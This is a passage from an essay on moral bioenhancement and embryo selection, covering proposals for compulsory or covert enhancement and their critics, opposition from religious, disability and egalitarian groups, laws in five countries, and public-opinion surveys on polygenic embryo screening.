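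A narrower proposal would make moral enhancement compulsory only for psychopaths. *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths* (Sirgiovanni and Garasic, 2020) describes an argument by Luca Malatesti and Elvio Baccarini that the state could justify such treatment by reasons the psychopath already has, even if he can't see that they support it. The proposal would affect far fewer people, but it depends on identifying them correctly. Clinicians would use a standard psychopathy checklist, which is a weak basis for changing somebody's personality by force because scores can vary with who employs the assessor. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid about 100 forensic experts to score the same offenders, and told some that they worked for the prosecution and others that they worked for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

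### Doing it in secret

Parker Crutchfield, a medical ethicist, argues in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019) that a compulsory programme would be better if nobody knew about it. He assumes that moral enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent Ultimate Harm. Since it would protect whole populations, he thinks it counts as public health, and he compares an open programme with a secret one by the values that public health officials usually weigh:

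- *Utility:* fewer people would escape a secret programme, and nobody would suffer from knowing about it.
- *Liberty:* a secret programme would need no fines or prison for refusers. It would also make Ultimate Harm less likely, and "dead people have no liberties".
- *Equality and fairness:* rich people couldn't pay a penalty to avoid it.
- *Transparency, trust and solidarity:* an open programme would do better.

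In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) defends a programme of moral enhancement that is compulsory and covert. He thinks the values in favour of such a programme outweigh those against it, and suggests putting the enhancing substance in the water supply, in vaccines or in the air of public buildings. His conclusion is conditional, and he accepts that a reader who finds secrecy intolerable could reject compulsion instead. The argument would then be a reason to make moral enhancement voluntary or to give it up.

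Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, replies that the case for secrecy depends on how much extra risk an open programme would bring, which nobody has estimated. Only about 3% of people in Britain refused the Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021, so disguising it as a flu vaccine would have gained the government little and could have been disastrous if discovered. A secret programme of moral enhancement would need many people to keep quiet, and Austin-Eames doubts that they all would. Crutchfield suggests that the staff might keep the secret better if they were morally enhanced too, but enhancement might also make them more honest and so more likely to reveal it.

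The CIA kept such a secret in 2011, when it used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that, after the news broke, vaccination of young children fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, compared with districts where support was weak.

Crutchfield's point about liberty is also doubtful. Austin-Eames observes that people who don't know about a restriction are still restricted, and just think they are freer than they are. An open programme at least lets people refuse and accept the penalty. The philosopher Alexander Zambrano had argued that people who knew about the programme could also reject the values it gave them. Crutchfield defends his position against Zambrano in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*. Austin-Eames reports Crutchfield's answer that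 an enhancement people could reject wouldn't work, and partly agrees, since people can't simply decide to stop wanting to help those they love.

A government could easily run a secret programme with embryos. Staff at IVF clinics routinely recommend an embryo by its appearance under a microscope, and parents usually accept their advice. The government could tell clinics to recommend the embryo with the lowest score for antisocial behaviour and give parents some other reason. But only one in forty American babies is born after IVF. Even if selection lowered malice by 0.3 standard deviations in all of them, the number of dangerously malicious people born would fall by only about 2% under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier. That benefit is very small compared with the damage to trust in fertility doctors.

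### Who would design the programme

If most people have serious moral defects, the people in charge of moral enhancement probably have them too. Andersson presents this as a dilemma for Persson and Savulescu in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*. If officials write the rules before anyone is enhanced, their defects will influence the rules. If they enhance people first, an unenhanced institution still has to supervise the process. If the officials' morals are good enough for the job, it is unclear why everyone else needs enhancement.

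Owen Schaefer replied under the post that the same reasoning would rule out moral education, since parents and teachers have moral defects too. He also thought Andersson exaggerated the premise. People may judge well most of the time but occasionally fail catastrophically, so they could use their usual good judgement to design safeguards against those failures. Heavy drinkers do something similar when they hand over their car keys before a party. Andersson answered that education is less risky because a pupil can stop listening.

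The reply refutes the claim that flawed people can never improve themselves, but whether they can notice and correct their mistakes matters more. The abuses of eugenics ended partly because judges, scientists and victims kept objecting. A programme that changed moral attitudes could leave fewer people inclined to object, and the faults of one that worked through embryos might take twenty years to appear. *Buck v. Bell* also shows that careful procedure isn't enough, since the hearings, notices and appeals that Holmes praised in Virginia's law all led to the wrong decision.

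Another commenter suggested that moral enhancement could spread without a central authority if police forces, hospitals and banks preferred to hire people who could prove they had had it, because others would then take it to compete for jobs. Employers would then decide what counts as good instead of a central authority, and someone else pointed out that an employer may want loyalty, just as a government may want ideological conformity.

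### Who opposes each aim

Many religious opponents object to selecting embryos for any trait, because it means discarding or freezing the others. The Catholic Church condemned embryo screening on this ground in 2008. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) add that ranking embryos turns children into consumer products and weakens unconditional love. They would object even if the scores were perfect, and they treat intelligence and personality alike. Catholic Exchange's *Is It Immoral Not to Design Your Baby?* (2012) likewise reported, as a single radical proposal, Savulescu's hope that "rational design" would make society more intelligent and less violent.

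The political right is nevertheless divided. Waters and colleagues quote a partner at Founders Fund, the conservative donor Peter Thiel's investment firm, as saying that people who choose a spouse are already "using a form of eugenics". They reply that a spouse can say yes or no. Conservatives who distrust government have a further reason to oppose moral enhancement in particular. The Spectator Australia mocked Crutchfield's plan for the water supply and his claim that it would promote liberty.

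Disability advocates have mostly criticised selection against low intelligence and physical impairment. Heidi Crowter, a British campaigner with Down syndrome, challenged in court a law that allows abortion up to birth for serious disability but not otherwise, saying it implied she was worth less than other people. The Court of Appeal rejected her case in 2022. Selection for moral traits could give others a similar complaint. The largest genetic study of impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour included ADHD as one of its seven measures, so a company that sold a morality score based on the results would rank people with ADHD as morally worse.

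Egalitarians object to choosing intelligence mainly because richer families can buy an advantage. Price matters less for moral traits, because a rich family's generous child also benefits poorer neighbours. In 2014 Sparrow raised a different egalitarian worry. Democracies give everyone one vote partly because nobody is recognised as a morally better sort of person. If a test could identify some people as more moral by nature, they might claim a right to rule. An authoritarian government could make good use of even a bogus test.

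Critics concerned with race point to history and to bad data. Trejo, writing with Martschenko, recalls how often people have used genetics to justify racist beliefs and violence. Genetic scores that work best for people of European ancestry could add to this if the public mistook their errors for real differences between groups. The fear is greatest for criminality, because arrests and convictions partly reflect how the police treat different groups. In 1992 the US National Institutes of Health withdrew money from a conference on genetics and crime after critics warned that it would encourage racism. The organisers held it three years later, and protesters interrupted it. Intelligence research has provoked similar anger, but companies now sell genetic scores for intelligence.

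### Why clinics sell intelligence and not virtue

CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, body mass index, hair colour, eye colour and intelligence. The list does not include honesty or generosity. Waters and colleagues say some companies also offer indicators of personality, but a score for a trait such as anxiety or extraversion does not measure moral goodness.

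Part of the explanation is scientific, since a company can check an intelligence score against reasoning tests but has no agreed test of honesty. American advertising rules would add to the difficulty. The advertising industry's watchdog has already faulted Nucleus's claims about IQ, and a company would find it much harder to prove that it had identified which embryo would become the kindest person.

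The other part is what parents want. Trejo recounts that Steve Hsu, who co-founded Genomic Prediction, once said people would be interested in a test that tripled their child's chance of admission to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is hard to imagine the same pitch for a trait like honesty, but there is some demand for moral traits. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people are also open to screening for antisocial behaviour. A company that entered this market would probably sell a lower risk of a diagnosis such as conduct disorder, which sounds medical, rather than a higher chance of virtue.

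### The law in five countries

| Country | Choosing an embryo by predicted intelligence | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal | Blocked through the federal budget |
| United Kingdom | Illegal for clinics | Crime, up to ten years in prison |
| Germany | Crime, up to one year in prison | Crime, up to five years in prison |
| France | Illegal | Illegal |
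| China | Outside the permitted medical uses | Crime, up to seven years in prison |

No federal law in the United States limits the traits parents may select for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule extending its oversight to tests that laboratories develop themselves, but a federal court struck it down in March 2025. For embryo editing, however, Congress has used the yearly budget since late 2015 to stop the FDA from considering trials that involve heritable changes, and nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the agency's permission. This barrier would lapse if Congress did not renew it. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

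Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act allows clinics to test embryos only for listed purposes, mainly to look for a particular genetic abnormality that the embryo is at risk of having and that could cause serious illness or disability. Predicted intelligence isn't on the list, so clinics may not select embryos for it, but laboratories may produce data from which somebody else can calculate it. Ilic (2026), in *Embryo testing*, observes that technology now yields more information about embryos than doctors can use, and asks where the line between information and selection should fall. The Act also limits some parents' choices by forbidding clinics to prefer an embryo known to have a serious abnormality over one without it. Deaf campaigners objected when Parliament debated this rule in 2008, because it could stop deaf parents from choosing a deaf child.

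Germany's Embryo Protection Act makes genetic testing of embryos a crime, with exceptions for a high risk of serious inherited disease and for damage likely to cause a miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics committee must approve each case. The Act also bans changes to the human germline. France's Civil Code forbids any eugenic practice aimed at organising the selection of people, and the maximum sentence is thirty years. It also forbids changing genetic characteristics in order to alter a person's descendants. French couples may have embryos tested only if they are likely to have a child with a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease.

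In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. The health ministry's standards allow embryo testing for genetic disease and forbid choosing a child's sex without a medical reason. But under a 1994 act, couples whom doctors judged unfit to have children because of a serious hereditary disease could marry only if they agreed to sterilisation or long-term contraception.

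None of the five countries treats intelligence and moral traits differently. The European laws allow selection against serious disease and forbid nearly all other selection. This rule can be hard to apply when a disease affects character. In 1993 Han Brunner and colleagues described a Dutch family in which several men had a broken copy of the MAOA gene. The men had mildly low intelligence and sudden outbursts of aggression, and some had committed arson or attempted rape. A British clinic could ask permission to test embryos for this mutation on the grounds that it causes a serious genetic disorder. Parents who used the test would be selecting against both low intelligence and bad conduct, although British law forbids selecting embryos for high intelligence or good character.

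## What the public thinks

Early surveys suggested that the public distinguishes disease from other traits, as European law does, with strong support for testing for serious illness and much less for anything else. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), a team that included Savulescu, tested whether people still make this distinction when they have to choose an embryo. Their study, *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, covered low intelligence and antisocial behaviour alongside two medical conditions, so its results bear on both cognitive and moral enhancement.

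### Asking for a test and acting on the result

The team recruited 1,467 American adults to match the national population. They asked 735 of them to imagine having IVF and to say whether they would test their embryos for each of four things. The other 732 never had to decide about testing. They saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and picked one from each pair. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, the press release for the study, gives the results:

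| | Would test embryos for it | Fall in an embryo's chance of being picked if its risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

A fall of 40 points could mean that people picked embryos with average risk 70% of the time and those with raised risk 30%. The same study with 623 adults in China gave a similar pattern with slightly larger gaps.

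Taken together, the two medical conditions, heart disease and vision impairment, attracted more interest in testing than low IQ and antisocial behaviour did, but only because of heart disease. Vision impairment came last both in interest in testing and when people chose between embryos, so people were clearly not sorting the four into medical and non-medical.

Low IQ ranks above antisocial behaviour in the first task and below it in the second. Different people did the two tasks. The first measures how many people want the information, while the second measures how strongly it sways a choice, including the choices of people who would never have asked for it. Awad calls the reluctance to ask "deliberate ignorance". It would produce the reversal if people feel it most about antisocial behaviour, which is plausible. Ordering such a test may feel like suspecting a child of something before it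 is born, and people who blame bad behaviour on upbringing may expect a genetic test to be useless. In the second task, the researchers supplied the information and presented the risk as real, which left people to think about raising a child who might hurt others, perhaps starting with the family. This explanation goes beyond the data, and the four-point difference in the second task is small enough that it may be partly due to chance.

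Savulescu concludes that policy should consider how a trait affects the child's life, however the trait is labelled. The figures for low IQ and heart disease fit that view well. But antisocial behaviour mostly harms other people, so participants who avoided it may have wanted to protect future victims, as procreative altruism recommends, or to make their own lives easier. Savulescu has defended embryo selection for 25 years, so it is reassuring that the journal accepted the design and hypotheses before the team collected any data. The team reported that two of its seven hypotheses failed.

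The choices were hypothetical, and because people had to pick one embryo from each pair, even a mild preference could decide the choice. The researchers presented all four risks in the same simple format, although real scores predict behavioural traits much less well among siblings. Parents who knew how poorly a score predicts these traits might give it less weight.

Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ and antisocial behaviour, whereas earlier researchers had asked about seeking high IQ and prosocial behaviour. The team thinks this difference in wording may largely explain why 61% were open to testing for the non-medical traits, more than earlier work had suggested. In a clinic, both aims generally lead to the same choice, because the embryo least likely to have a low IQ is generally also the most likely to have a high one. But parents can reasonably care more about avoiding an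 IQ of 75 than about reaching 130, since low scores are associated with worse health and less happiness. They can also dread raising a bully without wanting a child who gives everything away. The results are therefore good evidence that many people would select against antisocial behaviour, but weak evidence that they would select for kindness.

### Earlier surveys

*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,435 Americans, who seemed much less keen on choosing embryos for intelligence than for health. Overall, 72% approved of screening embryos with polygenic scores. About 77% approved of selecting embryos for physical health and 72% for psychiatric health, but only 36% for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits such as height. For intelligence, 37% approved of screening, 23% were unsure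 and the rest disapproved.

More people approved if the parents wanted only to prepare for the child, with approval for behavioural traits rising to 47%. This looks like the opposite of Awad's finding, in which people seemed more willing to use information than to ask for it. But Furrer's team asked what people would approve of others doing, while Awad's asked what they would do themselves.

A year earlier, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, had asked 6,823 Americans about a deliberately controversial use. Each person considered either embryo selection, gene editing or a course for the SAT, the American college admissions test. They were told that the service was free and would raise a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%. Those considering a genetic service were also told to assume that it was safe and that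 they were already having IVF. The average stated likelihood of using the service was 43% for embryo selection, 34% for editing and 69% for the course. Ball's figure of more than four in ten Americans comes from this survey, but 43% is an average likelihood, not a share of people. Of those asked about embryo selection, 38% thought they were more likely than not to use it.

Meyer's team also tested social pressure by telling some people that one in ten prospective parents used the service, and others that nine in ten did. The higher figure raised willingness to select by only five points, which gives little support to the fear that parents will select only because everyone else does. However, real parents would also see their child losing places to selected classmates, and a sentence in a survey can't reproduce that experience.

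People are less willing to have embryos screened if they would have to undergo IVF for it or pay a high price. In the Harvard survey, 82% were at least slightly interested in screening if they were already having IVF, but only 30% would probably or definitely consider having IVF to get it. Half of those interested would pay no more than $1,000, a sixth of what Nucleus charges.

Opinion also varies between countries. Haining, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, put Meyer's questions to 1,438 people in Singapore and found an average willingness to use embryo selection of 57%, 14 points higher than among Meyer's American respondents. The true difference is probably a little larger, because everyone in Singapore was told that 10% of people used it, while half of Meyer's respondents were told 90%. The researchers suggest that Singapore's emphasis on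 education explains the difference. However, Singaporeans were about as keen as Americans on exam courses, so the difference seems specific to genetic methods.

By contrast, *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* found that about 55% of Muslim undergraduates there rejected embryo screening and 21% accepted it. One student said that God had made everyone for a reason. Religion can't be the whole explanation, because in Singapore the Malays, most of whom are Muslim, were the most willing ethnic group, at 70%. Haining and colleagues suggest that Malays there may see selection as a way to improve their children's chances, since other groups often outcompete them for university places and jobs. The Singapore survey had few Malay respondents, so the 70% figure is uncertain.

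### How firm the approval is

People can approve of embryo screening and still worry about it. In the Harvard survey, about 55% were very or extremely worried that it would promote eugenics, and about as many that it would give parents false expectations. Furrer's team then ran an experiment with another 192 people, half of whom rated a list of 13 such concerns before giving their opinion and half afterwards. Approval was 71% among those who saw the concerns last and 43% among those who saw them first. Seeing the concerns first raised uncertainty from 19% to 43% and disapproval by about four points.

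The sample was small and not representative. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the true fall in approval could be anywhere from about 15 to 41 points. The people who saw the list of concerns first were no more worried than the others, so the list seems to have made them take into account worries they would have had anyway. A list of benefits might have pushed opinion the other way. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, warns that high approval in such surveys may reflect a first impression rather than considered judgement.

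Worry about eugenics is tied more closely to screening embryos for traits than to screening them for diseases. In *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening*, Barlevy, Furrer and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,423 Americans about 12 conditions and 12 traits. Worry about eugenics correlated more strongly with disapproval of screening for traits than with disapproval of screening for conditions. The team also interviewed 27 fertility doctors and 26 IVF patients, who more often saw screening as eugenic when they discussed traits. The survey can't show whether worry about eugenics causes disapproval or whether people who already disapprove find "eugenics" a convenient word for their objection.

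The history doesn't fit this distinction very well. Officials who sterilised people for being "feeble-minded" claimed to be preventing a hereditary defect, so calling something a condition doesn't protect against eugenics. The doctors and patients also had trouble keeping to this distinction. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that some of them brought up autism, Down syndrome or learning disabilities when the interviewer asked about intelligence.

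### Traits that feel like part of the self

People may resist moral enhancement because they think of kindness as part of who they are. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, tested this with drugs that healthy young people might take themselves. The researchers asked people how fundamental each of 19 traits was to personal identity. Reflexes and rote memory ranked lowest, concentration was also in the lower half, and empathy and kindness ranked highest (Mind Hacks, 2008, *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications*). People were most reluctant to enhance the traits they considered most fundamental. Only 13% would take a drug to increase their empathy and 9% to increase their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait (Carter, 2015, *Putting a Price on Empathy*).

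Other research supports the idea that people link morality with identity. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, who asked people about cases such as a brain transplant. Participants thought that losing moral traits would change who someone is more than losing other mental abilities would.

A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias offered a less flattering explanation for the reluctance, pointing out that "I desire to enhance" comes close to "I admit a deficit". People easily admit to a poor memory, but few will tell a researcher that they aren't kind enough. Another reader worried about being kind in situations that don't call for it, which is close to the fear of exploitation.

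The reluctance also depends on how sellers describe the drug. When Riis and colleagues used an advertising slogan that presented it as enabling people to be themselves, the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. Carter notes that they tested the slogan only for social comfort (ease in meeting new people), which people regard as less fundamental than kindness. Carter uses the findings to argue against Rakić's suggestion that governments could encourage voluntary moral enhancement with tax cuts and retirement benefits. If people regard kindness as priceless, an offer of money for changing it may offend them, and a large offer may make them suspect a catch. That is possible, but the findings show reluctance to take a pill, which is a much milder reaction than outrage.

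None of this transfers easily to embryos. An embryo has no established character to betray, and parents who choose a kind child don't have to admit that they are unkind themselves. In Awad's second task, information about antisocial behaviour affected people's choices slightly more than information about IQ, whereas they should have hesitated to use it if they thought moral traits were off limits.

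People object to the method of enhancement as well as the aim. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully who could join a programme to increase empathy. Some read that the child would take a daily pill and others that the child would play a daily video game, with both programmes described as safe and effective. On a scale from 0 to 100, support was 42 points lower for the pill. Support for making the bully take the pill was about 13 points higher if the bully was someone else's child, though that estimate is imprecise.

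### What opinion can settle

Some of the ethical arguments rest on predictions about behaviour, for which surveys provide evidence. Egalitarians fear that advantaged families will use selection most. In Meyer's survey, Americans with degrees put their likelihood of selecting at 48%, against 40% for those without, even though the service was free. In Singapore the gap was between richer households, at 65%, and poorer ones, at 54%. People who think moral enhancement would have to be compulsory assume that few parents would choose it. The finding that 58% were willing to test for antisocial behaviour suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for avoiding the worst traits.

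Surveys can also undermine a law whose only defence is that the public agrees with it. Awad's results are a serious problem for a minister who says the line between medical and other uses reflects what people want, but they don't affect one who defends it on the grounds that genetic scores for behaviour are unreliable or that competition between parents is wasteful.

Majority support does not make a choice right. In 1937 a poll for *Fortune* found that about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives". Opinion can also change faster than the arguments do. Meyer and colleagues recall that most Americans objected to IVF in 1969, but over 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. The birth of a healthy baby eased fears about safety, but it had no bearing on whether discarding embryos is wrong. Meyer's team and Haining's say public attitudes should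 inform policy without deciding it.

People who would refuse a test but act on its result aren't necessarily confused. An examiner may prefer to mark papers without names because a familiar name could sway her. Similarly, a couple might refuse an IQ score because they know they would use it and believe they shouldn't. Dominic Wilkinson, one of Awad's co-authors, advises prospective parents to think less about what they want to know than about which information would change their decision. This is good advice for people who are merely squeamish, but a couple who believe they shouldn't act on the score would be right to ignore it.

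People may also want laws that differ from the choices they would make as parents. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral views of a drug strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone may want less inequality and still buy a test that adds to it. If selection did nothing except help one child beat another to a scholarship, two competing families would both tell a pollster that they would select, and both would be better off under a ban. When Furrer's team asked about the law, 78% said they would vote to allow polygenic screening. But the question was about screening in general, and fewer than half as many approved of selecting embryos for behavioural traits.
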